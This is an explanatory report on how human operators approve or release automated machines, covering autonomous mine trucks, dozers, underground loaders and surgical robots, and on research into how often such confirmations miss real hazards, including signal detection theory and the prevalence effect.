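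Farm machinery offers a clearer example of a remote release. Sabanto's *Obstacle detection override* describes a feature for autonomous tractors that lets an operator view live camera feeds, certify that the path is safe and resume the job. Previously, someone had to visit the field. The operator can use the override only if the front camera is working, the video is live and the tractor stopped because of an obstacle. A front camera would not be enough for a haul truck, which often has to reverse towards an excavator or a tipping point.

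### The trucks that drove off

In December 2019, a communications trailer failed at an open-pit mine in Western Australia and reduced wireless coverage. Two autonomous trucks stopped, and two operators went out to recover them manually. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume by themselves.

WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator, reports that the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the control system was projecting a safety bubble to keep the trucks away from those vehicles. Staff followed instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their last command.

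The two operators were about to board when they heard the horns. One got into the cab and took control of the moving truck. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Deactivating the last vehicle had the same effect as confirming a release, though nobody intended it that way. According to WorkSafe WA, no one had to confirm that the road was clear or that people were away from the trucks. Checking every query carefully cannot prevent a release like this, because the operator receives no query.

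The regulator lists among the contributory causes that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls. The operators had also missed the mode lights, and earlier network problems may have desensitised them to the danger, which is plausible but hard to establish after the event. The override and the trucks' inability to detect a person about to board are firmer findings, and better training would not remove either of them. NSW Resources Regulator's *Fact sheet* (2025) lists effective isolation among the controls for collisions involving autonomous equipment. Isolation cuts a machine off from its energy so that it cannot move, which would have protected both operators whatever the control system did.

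Sending a person to restart a truck has its own risks. In another of the summaries, from October 2018, a truck had stopped on a ramp and other autonomous trucks were passing it in a single lane. A worker came to recover the stopped truck, started it and drove up the ramp into the path of a truck coming from behind. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that a restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position and the driver had no indication of this delay. The driver also could not see the other truck. A person at the truck can inspect the road ahead but may know less than the control room about the surrounding traffic.

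### When the network comes back

The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) describes a collision in August 2023. The trucks on an autonomous circuit lost communications while one was in position beside an excavator. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, communications came back and the truck began to reverse. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time. The truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm, but nobody was hurt.

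Australia's Mining Monthly identified the mine as Goonyella, run by BHP Mitsubishi Alliance. Le Roux told the magazine that the equipment had no defects. The inspectorate asked other mines whether their trucks sound an alarm before restarting after an outage, and whether someone has to contact every operator on the circuit first.

It is unclear from either account whether the truck restarted by itself or somebody released it. If it restarted by itself, the system lacked a confirmation step that might have protected the excavator operator. If somebody released it, that person did not know, or did not ask, where the operator was. The inspectorate's question about contacting operators would address both cases only if the truck could not move until the operators had replied.

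A similar collision took place in February 2019 at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia. A reversing truck lost its connection and stopped. According to a press report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, when the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was. It then reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some kind of communications error between the truck and the control room. It is unclear from the published accounts why the truck hit an obstacle it had detected, or whether anyone had told it to continue.

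Both collisions followed a network outage. Many trucks may stop at once during an outage, so a controller who can manage the occasional stop may have much less time for each restart just after the network returns.

### Dozers and underground loaders

Some mining machines automate only part of the job, and one operator takes control of several in turn. The table compares these machines with haul trucks, using figures and descriptions from Burgess-Limerick and colleagues.

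| Machine | Machines per person | What the person can see | When the person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | About 25, according to one controller | Map and truck status, but not the road surface | Stops, failed assignments and changes to the plan |
| Semi-autonomous dozer | Up to 4 | Four cameras on each dozer | First push of each job, then at least every 12 passes |
| Underground loader | 3 at Northparkes | Cameras and laser scans of the tunnel | Every time the loader fills its bucket |

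Dozer and loader operators have a better view than truck controllers, but they can look closely at only one machine at a time. A 2019 collision at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, shows the risk. A trainee under instruction was supervising three dozers, each pushing material along its own slot. The trainee's screen showed the views from the selected dozer's four cameras, and a small panel at the side showed two views from each of the other dozers.

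An excavator was working behind the slots. At about 1.40 pm it moved into one of them just as a dozer was reversing along it, although the mine's procedures did not allow manned machines in an active slot. The trainee had been watching a second dozer, then switched to a third to find out why it had stopped pushing. The reversing dozer hit the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. For about 14 seconds the dozer kept driving towards its programmed position, hitting the excavator several times, until it lost traction and its control system shut it down. Garvin Burns, the state's chief inspector of mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the collision trapped the excavator driver, who was rescued unhurt. He blamed poor sight lines and a breakdown in communications, among other factors.

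The dozer had not stopped or sent a query before the collision, so the trainee did not make a false release. But the incident shows a drawback of relying on one person to deal with stops, because the stopped dozer, which was safe where it stood, drew the trainee's attention away from the one still moving. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider the mistake entirely understandable, since the picture of the excavator was available but small and off to one side.

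Mines keep people further away from autonomous underground loaders, which carry ore from where it was blasted to a dumping point. The operator fills the bucket by remote control and switches the loader to automatic, and the loader then drives to the dump, empties the bucket and returns. Mines keep pedestrians and other vehicles out of the area while the loader is working. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found no reports of injuries from autonomous loaders, and think this separation is part of the reason.

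The process can still fail at the restart. Underground staff have activated automated equipment in a closed-off area while people were working at another face, the part of the tunnel where miners extract the rock. The loader's cameras may show an empty tunnel when someone is round the corner. The operator therefore needs a headcount or a barrier check, as well as the camera view, to know that everyone has left the whole area before releasing the machine.

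The closest evidence of rubber-stamping in mining comes from Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales. Its loaders originally sent operators many fault messages that mattered to engineers but not to daily operation, and operators had to acknowledge each one. At least once, an operator who had become used to these messages failed to react to a critical error, with potentially serious consequences. The mine then reduced the number of messages. This single reported lapse does not show how often operators acknowledged serious faults without reading them.

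The mine also let its crews decide how many loaders each operator should control. One operator could manage four but found it too tiring, and the crews settled on three. Some crews assigned three loaders to each operator, while others let any of the three operators on shift take any loader. The second arrangement helps when one operator is busy, but an operator who takes over a stopped loader may not have seen what happened before it stopped.

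### What control-room studies found

Chirgwin's *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021) is the broadest field study of mine controllers. Over six years she observed seven control rooms at four Australian companies and informally interviewed more than 100 people. She also worked as a controller for five months. Controllers who had expected automation to make their work easier told her that it had increased their workload and how much they had to communicate. Some worked up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break because nobody could replace them.

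Burgess-Limerick and colleagues add that controllers must handle radio calls, phone calls and people in the room at the same time. Staff in the pit cannot tell when a controller is already busy, and may not realise how long their last request will take. A worker who radios that the road is clear may therefore be talking to a controller who is handling a different truck. Given these findings, rushed clearances are likely, but neither study measured how accurately controllers cleared stopped machines. Chirgwin's experience of the job probably helped her notice what a visitor would miss, though she acknowledges it could also have biased her.

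Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas studied what operators notice at an underground mine with automated loaders for their World Mining Congress paper, *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*. They interviewed ten people, including five control-room operators, and observed the work for three days. The alarms made no sound, so an operator looking at the wrong screen could miss that a loader needed attention. Operators commonly recognised alerts about faulty cameras and sensors, but not all of them mentioned conditions in the tunnel.

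Shift handovers were short and differed between operators, so if a machine stops near the end of a shift, the next operator may restart it without knowing that someone has gone to inspect it. Operators also felt isolated from the crews underground, who were on a different shift. The Wi-Fi dropped out so often during the visit that the loaders could not run consistently, so the researchers saw little normal operation. The study covered only five control-room operators at one mine, so it can identify weaknesses but cannot show how common they are.

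Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues at the University of Queensland and the University of Pittsburgh have also tested whether mines could find such weaknesses in advance. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* compares four methods of identifying hazards. Of the two traditional methods, preliminary hazard analysis lists unwanted events and their causes, while failure mode analysis works through what happens when each component fails. The two newer methods pay more attention to how people and software interact. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines what happens if someone gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order. Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) considers the different ways people might carry out a task, including by guessing, copying others or responding automatically.

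Hassall and colleagues held a one-day workshop on each of three cases: autonomous haulage, automated longwall coal mining and a remotely controlled processing plant. Eight or nine people from the industry took part in each. Participants rated the SAfER method highest for overall effectiveness, while the preliminary hazard analysis was easy to use and seemed most useful for identifying threats. The researchers concluded that no method was effective alone in all three cases.

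The 2019 incident with the two trucks supports the use of the newer methods. A failure mode analysis might have covered the communications trailer that failed, but the autonomous system worked as designed, and the danger came from what staff did next. STPA would have prompted the analysts to ask about cases such as staff deactivating a vehicle while someone is boarding a truck, though they might not have thought of that particular combination. The workshops measured what participants thought of the methods, using hypothetical mines, and did not test whether the methods predicted real incidents. Every workshop also covered STPA last, in the afternoon, so tiredness may have affected its ratings.

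### The missing error rate

No mine or regulator appears to have published an error rate per clearance. The available figures count incidents, most of which did not involve a clearance. The most common type in the 53 summaries from Western Australia was a manned vehicle entering an autonomous truck's path. There were 18 such cases, and seven ended in a collision.

Pascoe and colleagues had more data, covering 998 incidents at one mine. Between the financial years 2014 and 2018, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours and manually driven trucks 968, a difference of about a tenth. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same article for a fall of more than 90 per cent in the overall incident rate at BHP's Jimblebar mine during the four years that spanned the introduction of autonomous trucks. Other changes at the mine over those years may have contributed to that fall. Neither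 figure measures how often a controller released a truck into a real hazard, because both are based on hours or years rather than the number of stops cleared.

To calculate a miss rate, a mine would need to record every stop, who ended it and what that person had checked. Someone else would then have to use recordings or an inspection to establish whether the hazard was real, even when nothing went wrong after the restart. The mine would also need to record unintended releases, such as the one caused by deactivating a vehicle.

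Some of this information probably already exists. In January 2018, replays at a mine in Western Australia showed a light vehicle passing less than 10 metres in front of a turning autonomous truck. The driver had not reported it.

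## How does a surgeon approve a surgical robot's next step?

In most robotic operations the surgeon has no next step to approve, because the robot makes no movements of its own. The surgeon moves every instrument from a console while watching video from a camera inside the patient. The best-known system is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025.

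Two other arrangements do involve approval. In one, the surgeon approves a complete plan and the robot carries it out. Robots of this type already in clinical use include TSolution One, which works on bone, and CyberKnife, which aims radiation at tumours (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*). In the other, the robot proposes a step and waits for an answer, as a stopped train or truck might. Robots that operate on soft tissue in this way are still experimental. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous robotic surgery as largely confined to academic research, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0 (no autonomy).

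Surgeons who move every instrument still make safety checks, but the robot does not wait for the result. In a gallbladder removal, for example, the surgeon first clears away tissue until only two structures, a duct and an artery, are seen to enter the gallbladder, which is called the critical view of safety. Only then does the surgeon cut anything. The surgeon in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) confirmed this view while removing gallbladders from two live pigs with remotely controlled humanoid robots. A surgeon who mistakes one tube for another at this point will cut the wrong one, because the robot does not prompt them to check again.

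### Approving a boundary

One example of approving a plan is Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate that removes tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the device in 2017. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* cites Aquablation as evidence that a robot can complete an operation autonomously, given suitable human input and image planning.

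The surgeon mainly sets the boundary of the cut. An ultrasound probe in the rectum shows the prostate on a screen, and the surgeon marks how deep and how wide the water jet should cut along the length of the gland. The marked area should include the tissue that blocks the flow of urine and exclude the gland's outer capsule, the muscle that keeps the patient continent, and the tissue around the ejaculatory ducts. The surgeon then starts the jet with a foot pedal, watches the cut on the ultrasound and can stop the jet at any time.

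The robot will follow a wrong boundary just as precisely as a correct one. A cut too deep could breach the capsule and cause serious bleeding, and one too far towards the muscle could leave the patient incontinent. A boundary that is too small is safer, but may leave so much tissue that the patient needs another operation.

The same surgeon draws the boundary and approves it, so a surgeon who misread the ultrasound while drawing may well misread it again while checking. One approval covers the whole cut. After giving it, the surgeon can catch the mistake only by noticing it on the ultrasound while the jet is running.

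Robots that cut bone have an easier task, because bone keeps its shape. A plan based on a preoperative scan stays valid as long as the robot can locate the bone. These robots may not always follow a fixed plan, though. *ArthroCut* (2026) describes an experimental knee-replacement system that can adapt its cutting during the operation, which raises the question of whether the surgeon would have to approve each change. Saeidi and colleagues do not consider a preoperative plan workable for soft tissue, so their robot had to plan and request approval during the operation.

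### How STAR asked for approval

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed two cut ends of bowel together through small openings in the abdomen. The stitches must be evenly spaced and deep enough, or the join may leak. Before the robot started, the surgical team suspended the bowel ends on threads and placed fluorescent markers at the corners of the tissue.

1. The operator asked for a plan. One camera tracked the markers, and the software waited for the pause between breaths, when the tissue stops moving.
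2. A second camera measured the three-dimensional surface of the tissue, and the software generated two plans. One spaced the stitches evenly, with a target of 3 mm. The other added stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.
3. The software filtered out noise and predicted whether the tool would collide with the tissue. If a collision or a misplaced stitch seemed likely, it warned the operator, who could ask for a new plan.
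4. The operator chose one of the plans and approved it.
5. The robot placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
6. The camera took another image. If any marker had moved more than 3 mm, the software advised the operator to make a new plan. Otherwise it told the operator that the old plan was still usable.

If a stitch missed or did not go through both layers of tissue, the operator adjusted the robot's position slightly and repeated it.

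Unlike a railway crossing operator, STAR's operator got a suggestion from the software, which reported after each stitch whether the plan still held. This saves work but makes automation bias possible. The software would have reported that the plan still held after a shift of 2.9 mm, which is almost the full distance between two stitches. The operator also supervised from a flat picture, while the robot planned from a three-dimensional measurement. Saeidi and colleagues thought the picture was sufficient for supervision, but it shows depth poorly, and shallow stitches were one of the reasons for corrections.

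The team first tested STAR on five samples of artificial bowel. The robot placed 118 stitches, 83 per cent of them correctly at the first attempt. The operator made 20 corrections, 12 of them at corners. The average correction was 3.1 mm and the largest was 6 mm.

In four live pigs the figure fell to 66 per cent, with 29 corrections in 86 stitches. The animals varied in size, their tissue swelled and moved more, and the tool bent under the forces at the opening. Besides choosing a plan, the operator now also had to fine-tune the robot's starting position and approve the firing of the needle. For comparison, a surgeon joined the bowel of a fifth pig by hand.

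| Animal | Stitches | Corrections | Leak pressure after a week (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 24 | 4 | 0.23 |
| STAR, pig 2 | 17 | 7 | 0.12 |
| STAR, pig 3 | 24 | 11 | 1.2 |
| STAR, pig 4 | 21 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Surgeon, pig 5 | 21 | 9 | 1.2 |

The corrections show how often the operator found fault with a stitch, but not how often the operator accepted a bad one. They also don't distinguish a needle stopped before it fired, which would be a correct hold, from a stitch repeated because the needle had already gone in wrongly. Calculating a miss rate would require both the number of bad stitches the operator accepted and the number of correct holds.

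The leak test is the closest thing to an independent check on the operator's approvals. The team tested the joins at pressures up to 1.2 psi. Three of the five reached that limit, and the other two, both STAR's, failed far below it. One of the failures was in the pig with the fewest corrections, which might mean that the operator approved some weak stitches. It might equally be unrelated to the approvals, and four animals are too few to tell. Saeidi and colleagues found no difference in healing between STAR's joins and the surgeon's.

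### SRT-H and the move to live animals

A more recent robot, SRT-H, worked without approvals during its tests. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders with no human intervention. The gallbladders were outside the body, and the robot had not encountered any of them in training. It did only the clipping and cutting part of the operation, which ZME Science breaks down into 17 steps.

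SRT-H combines two models. A high-level model turns camera images into an instruction in words, and a low-level model turns that instruction into movement. If something goes wrong, the high-level model switches to a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The researchers trained SRT-H on about 18,000 demonstrations. In some, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

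The SRT-H robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. A video on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the high-level model redirects it to one. In a system that waited for approval, a surgeon would have to spot that error. With SRT-H, the surgeon supervises the robot rather than answering queries. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the surgeon could always stop the robot and take over.

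Eight successes are encouraging but don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed in 30 per cent of operations would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Tissue outside the body also does not bleed or move with breathing, although the researchers tried red dye as a substitute for blood.

Yee and colleagues, a separate group in Seoul, tested their robot on four live rabbits in 2026. It removed the appendix from three of them, using two arms and an electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with an electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it had done anything, and the team completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

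The robot's software was supposed to recognise which of four phases the operation had reached: approaching the appendix, lifting it, moving in to cut, and cutting. It agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 per cent of control steps, so the surgeon set the phase by pressing a key. The robot did not propose a phase for the surgeon to rubber-stamp, but the surgeon could still press the key too early. The three operations took between 14.7 and 34.2 seconds under the robot's control, so in the fastest one the surgeon had less than four seconds per phase on average.

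In simulator tests, the robot reached the appendix and closed its jaws on it safely in 81 per cent of attempts when it was given the correct phase, but in 25 per cent when it relied on the software's own estimate. The software made those phase errors, but a surgeon who pressed the key at the wrong time could cause similar failures.

The system had other safeguards besides the surgeon's key. The electrosurgical tool could fire only if the software had requested it twice in a row with a strong enough signal, the jaw was closed, the tool was armed and an operator interlock allowed it. These conditions prevent the current from coming on while the jaw is open, but they cannot verify that the jaw has closed on the right tissue.

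Before handing over control, the surgeon also checked whether the instruments' starting state was within the range covered by the training demonstrations. All six measurements were within range in the first rabbit, but only four were in each of the second and third, and the surgeon handed over anyway. Both of those operations succeeded, and Yee and colleagues do not present the range as a strict limit. But if surgeons often go ahead with some measurements out of range and nothing bad happens, the check may come to have little influence on their decisions.

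*Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) concludes that the most realistic near-term arrangement is for robots to do limited parts of an operation under a surgeon's supervision. If so, the surgeon's ability to recognise a bad step will matter for some time.

### Do surgeons notice when the computer is wrong?

No one seems to have published the most direct test, which would give surgeons a wrong plan during a robotic operation and count how many approve it. The surgical society SAGES warns in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that surgeons may passively accept an incorrect recommendation, but it does not measure how often this happens.

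*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* describes a 2026 pilot study of gallbladder removal by trainee surgeons with five to six years of postgraduate experience. Trainees who used the guidance identified the surface of the gallbladder more precisely than those without it, who were only 62 per cent accurate. Trainees who often misjudge the anatomy unaided might also struggle to notice when the guidance is wrong.

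*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* summarises another study, by Leon and colleagues, of how surgeons judge computer advice away from the operating table. The researchers wrote 15 complex heart surgery cases and had surgeons rate the answers of five language models. The surgeons then saw experts' answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57 per cent of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59 per cent the other way, so their initial mistakes were more often accepting bad advice than rejecting good advice. The percentages are small, but these surgeons were reading written answers specifically to judge them, and a surgeon in the middle of an operation has less time and more to attend to.

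The closest experiment that planted wrong suggestions involved radiologists, not surgeons. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 mammograms came with a wrong suggestion.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
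|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the computer's suggestion was wrong. This is worrying for surgical robots because a surgeon approving a suture plan also judges an image after the computer has offered an answer. But the radiologists' error rate can't be applied to surgeons, since a radiologist categorizes a still image, while a surgeon can move the camera, touch the tissue with an instrument and see how it responds. The surgeon also knows the patient and sees the consequences of a mistake at once. These advantages might make surgeons better at catching errors, but nobody appears to have tested this in a robotic operation.

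### Moving tissue and the cost of a pause

Unlike a crossing operator or a mine controller, a surgeon is responsible for only one machine, so the robot's questions never queue behind those of other machines. The surgeon has usually been watching since before the question arose, and so does not have to work out an unfamiliar scene from a picture that has just appeared.

Unlike a rock on a haul road, which stays where it is while the controller decides, bowel moves with every breath and changes shape as the robot pulls on it, so an approval that was right when the surgeon gave it can be wrong a few seconds later. To handle this, STAR measured the tissue again after each stitch and timed its movements to the breathing. Its breathing tracker was right about 90 per cent of the time in images from live pigs, so the timing could fail too. The problem is worse in the chest, where *The evolution of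 robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* lists breathing, shifting organs and the closeness of major blood vessels among the likely reasons for a delay in autonomous surgery.

Asking the surgeon more often would keep approvals up to date, but it takes time. STAR took an average of 62 minutes in the live pigs, compared with just under 26 for the surgeon working by hand. Planning took 8.5 of those minutes and supervision another 10.2. A human patient would spend that extra time under anaesthetic.

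Whether a surgical robot can safely pause for an answer depends on what it is doing when it stops. An instrument that is gently holding tissue out of the way can usually stay there for a while, but one that is pressing on a bleeding vessel or has pulled a stitch half tight may do harm whether it holds on or lets go. A surgeon who takes longer to check may therefore add to the risk, which is a better reason to answer quickly than the train delays a railway signaller worries about.

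Pauses can also come from faults. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a gallbladder operation on one pig, in which a veterinarian controlled the instruments from an experimental console. Data on the state of the robot at the operating table stopped updating, and the team had to restart the software. The interruption took up 3.7 of the 32.5 minutes in the robotic phase. No approval was involved, but the same fault would also have held up a robot waiting for an answer.

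### Operating from a distance

Surgeons have operated over long distances for decades. In 2001, a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a delay of about 155 milliseconds between the surgeon's movement and its appearance on the screen. A surgeon who controls every movement of the instruments has to slow down to compensate for the delay. Delay matters less when the surgeon only approves the robot's steps, as long as the approval doesn't have to arrive at an exact moment.

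When the STAR robot stitched bowel, the tissue stayed still for 1.14 seconds at the end of each breath and the needle took half a second to go through, which left about 0.64 seconds to spare. Suppose a distant surgeon had to see the tissue stop and then press a button, over a link as slow as the one Waymo reports for its overseas operators, about 0.25 seconds each way. Sending the picture and the command would take half a second, leaving the surgeon 0.14 seconds to react, which is too short for anyone.

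The surgeon would instead have to approve the stitch in advance and leave the robot to place it at the next pause in breathing. At STAR's test rate of 14 breaths a minute, the pause could be about four seconds later. Just before placing the stitch, the robot would need to check that the tissue was still where the surgeon had seen it.

Stopping the robot is harder to plan in advance. The arms in the rabbit operations could move at up to 50 mm a second. At that speed, with the same delay, an instrument would travel 25 mm between starting to go wrong and receiving a stop command, even if the surgeon reacted instantly. A surgeon in the same room would also need time to react, but there would be no network delay. Remote operation therefore calls for lower speeds or for limits that the robot enforces itself, such as the one that stopped the arm in the fourth rabbit.

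Someone also has to be with the patient. The team in Seoul could finish the fourth operation by hand because they were in the room, and the humanoid robots had a senior surgeon or a trained fellow at the bedside. If the link failed, a surgeon in another city would depend on such a colleague, who would need to know what the remote surgeon had last approved and whether the robot might still act on it. In the mines, trucks have started moving when a connection came back or a safety bubble disappeared. A surgical robot that acted on an old approval after an outage could stitch or cut in the wrong place because the tissue had moved, so the approval should expire when the link fails.

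## How often is a confirmation wrong?

Nobody appears to have published a miss rate for remote operators on railways, in mines or in surgery. The nearest figures, from laboratory experiments, train simulators and railway reliability tables, range from below 1 per cent to above 70 per cent, partly because they measure different things.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to false releases when hazards are rare. The chance that a query ends in a false release is p × m, where p is the share of queries that hide a real hazard and m is the share of those hazards the operator misses. Suppose p is 1 in 2,000. An operator who approves every query is right 99.95 per cent of the time but misses every hazard, so the chance of a false release is 1 in 2,000 per query. If the operator misses a tenth of the hazards, the chance is 1 in 20,000.

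If a share p of queries hide a hazard and an operator wrongly refuses a share f of the harmless ones, the chance that a query ends in a false hold is (1 − p) × f. When p is tiny, nearly all queries are harmless, so false holds can easily outnumber false releases. The table compares two imaginary operators who each answer 100,000 queries, 50 of which hide a hazard.

| | Approves everything | Misses 10% of hazards, wrongly holds 1% of harmless queries |
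|---|---|---|
| False releases | 50 | 5 |
| False holds | 0 | About 1,000 |
| Correct answers | 99.95% | 99.0% |

The operator who looks lets through a tenth as many hazards as the one who never looks, but gives about 20 times as many wrong answers. A company that ranked the two by their share of correct answers would therefore prefer the one who never looks. Waymo says it measures its operators on correctness, and a missed hazard would barely change a score averaged over all queries.

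The careful operator's refusals would also look bad to a manager who reviewed them, because only 45 of the roughly 1,045 holds involve a real hazard and the rest delay work without protecting anyone.

### Eyesight and caution

An operator can miss a hazard because it is hard to see or because they want more evidence before refusing to confirm. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare experiments on visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects.

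The operator's impression of danger on each look at a picture can be modelled as a number. Harmless scenes produce numbers scattered around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scenes with a hazard produce a similar curve centred on a higher number. The distance between the two centres is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). It is high for a sharp, well-lit picture and closer to 0 for a blurred one.

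The criterion is the amount of evidence the operator demands before refusing. If the impression is stronger than a cut-off k, the operator holds the machine, and otherwise releases it. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x:

- miss rate = Φ(k − d′)
- false-hold rate = 1 − Φ(k)

With a d′ of 2, the neutral cut-off is 1, halfway between the two centres.

| d′ | Cut-off | Hazards missed | Harmless scenes held |
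|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (neutral) | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 (shifted towards approval) | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 16% | 2.3% |

The operators in the top two rows have the same eyesight and the same picture, but differ by one standard deviation in their willingness to approve. The greater willingness triples the misses and removes most of the false holds. The better picture in the bottom row cuts the misses back to 16 per cent without adding false holds. Telling operators to be more careful only moves their cut-off for approving, so they catch more hazards but also cause more delays.

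The best cut-off depends on how rare hazards are and how serious each kind of mistake is. An operator who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would refuse only when a hazard was more likely than not. With a d′ of 2 and one hazard in 2,000 queries, the cut-off would be 4.8 and the operator would miss 99.7 per cent of hazards, which is almost the same as approving everything.

The neutral cut-off would be best if a false release were about 2,000 times as bad as a false hold. The cut-off that misses half the hazards would be best if a false release were only about 270 times as bad. Most people would probably consider a train hitting a pedestrian worse than 2,000 short delays, and would want operators to be more cautious than neutral. But at a crossing workstation with 160 to 200 operations a day, even the neutral cut-off would mean 25 to 32 false holds daily, which is too many for any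 railway to run. So either operators usually have a much clearer view than a d′ of 2 implies, or they lean heavily towards approval.

Both are probably true, because d′ changes with the scene. A car stopped on the rails in daylight is almost impossible to mistake for an empty crossing, but a person standing still in shadow may be nearly invisible. An average over all scenes would hide those where operators are most likely to fail.

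The theory also assumes that the operator looked. Someone who rubber-stamps a query has formed no impression of the scene, so a sharper picture or a lower cut-off will not help until they look.

### People miss more when hazards are rare

Laboratory experiments suggest that rarity itself makes people miss things, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) made the effect widely known. Participants looked for tools among overlapping, partly transparent objects on a noisy background, rather like an X-ray of a suitcase, and the researchers varied how often a tool was present.

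| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The last column, p × m, is calculated from the other two. As tools became rarer, people missed fewer in total, but their chance of missing any particular tool more than quadrupled. They almost never reported a tool that was not there, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03 per cent.

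A prevalence of 1 in 2,000 is one-twentieth of the lowest in that experiment. The closest evidence comes from a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. They spotted 27 per cent of these very rare items, but 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time.

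The miss rate of 73 per cent cannot be applied directly to level crossings, because the players were not trained staff with lives depending on their answers, and they had many kinds of item to remember. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise because the players had seldom seen them. The result does suggest that the rarity of each kind of hazard matters, as well as the rarity of hazards overall. An operator who occasionally sees cars stuck between the barriers might still be poor at spotting a rarer hazard, such as someone crouched beside a barrier machine.

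In the broadest check on the effect, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of targets (1 to 30 per cent) and a higher one (40 to 60 per cent). Low prevalence moved people's criterion by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". (This is measured against the variation in the experiments' results, so the unit differs from the one in the worked example.) Sensitivity changed by 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero. People could tell targets from non-targets as well as before but demanded more evidence before they reported a target. Psychologists call this shift "conservative", although it increases the risk when an operator is releasing trains.

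Training does not seem to protect people from missing rare targets, as Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates at work as high as 30 per cent among radiologists and 95 per cent among baggage screeners. These are the upper ends of the published ranges, and the images and targets differ greatly from those in a control room.

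The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller experiments tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Caruso and colleagues also found about 140 qualifying comparisons but could get usable data for fewer than half. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2 and 5 per cent, and few were below 1 per cent, so any figure for a prevalence of 1 in 2,000 is an extrapolation.

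Feedback is another reason for doubt, because the shift was larger when people were told after every picture whether they had been right. When nearly every message is "correct, nothing there", people quickly learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people watched moving road scenes for hazards. The prevalence effect appeared only when the viewers received feedback.

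Remote operators rarely get feedback on each answer. At a crossing, the monitor goes blank and then usually shows another crossing. Laboratory miss rates may therefore overstate theirs, as Caruso and colleagues suggest for many real searches. But an operator with years of experience already knows that trapped people are rare, and may take each uneventful train as proof that the last check was good enough. No experiment on crossing operators has settled whether the lack of feedback or this experience matters more.

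The shifted criterion may not be the whole explanation either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering, which fits the quiet afternoon at Ashfield better than a shifted criterion does.

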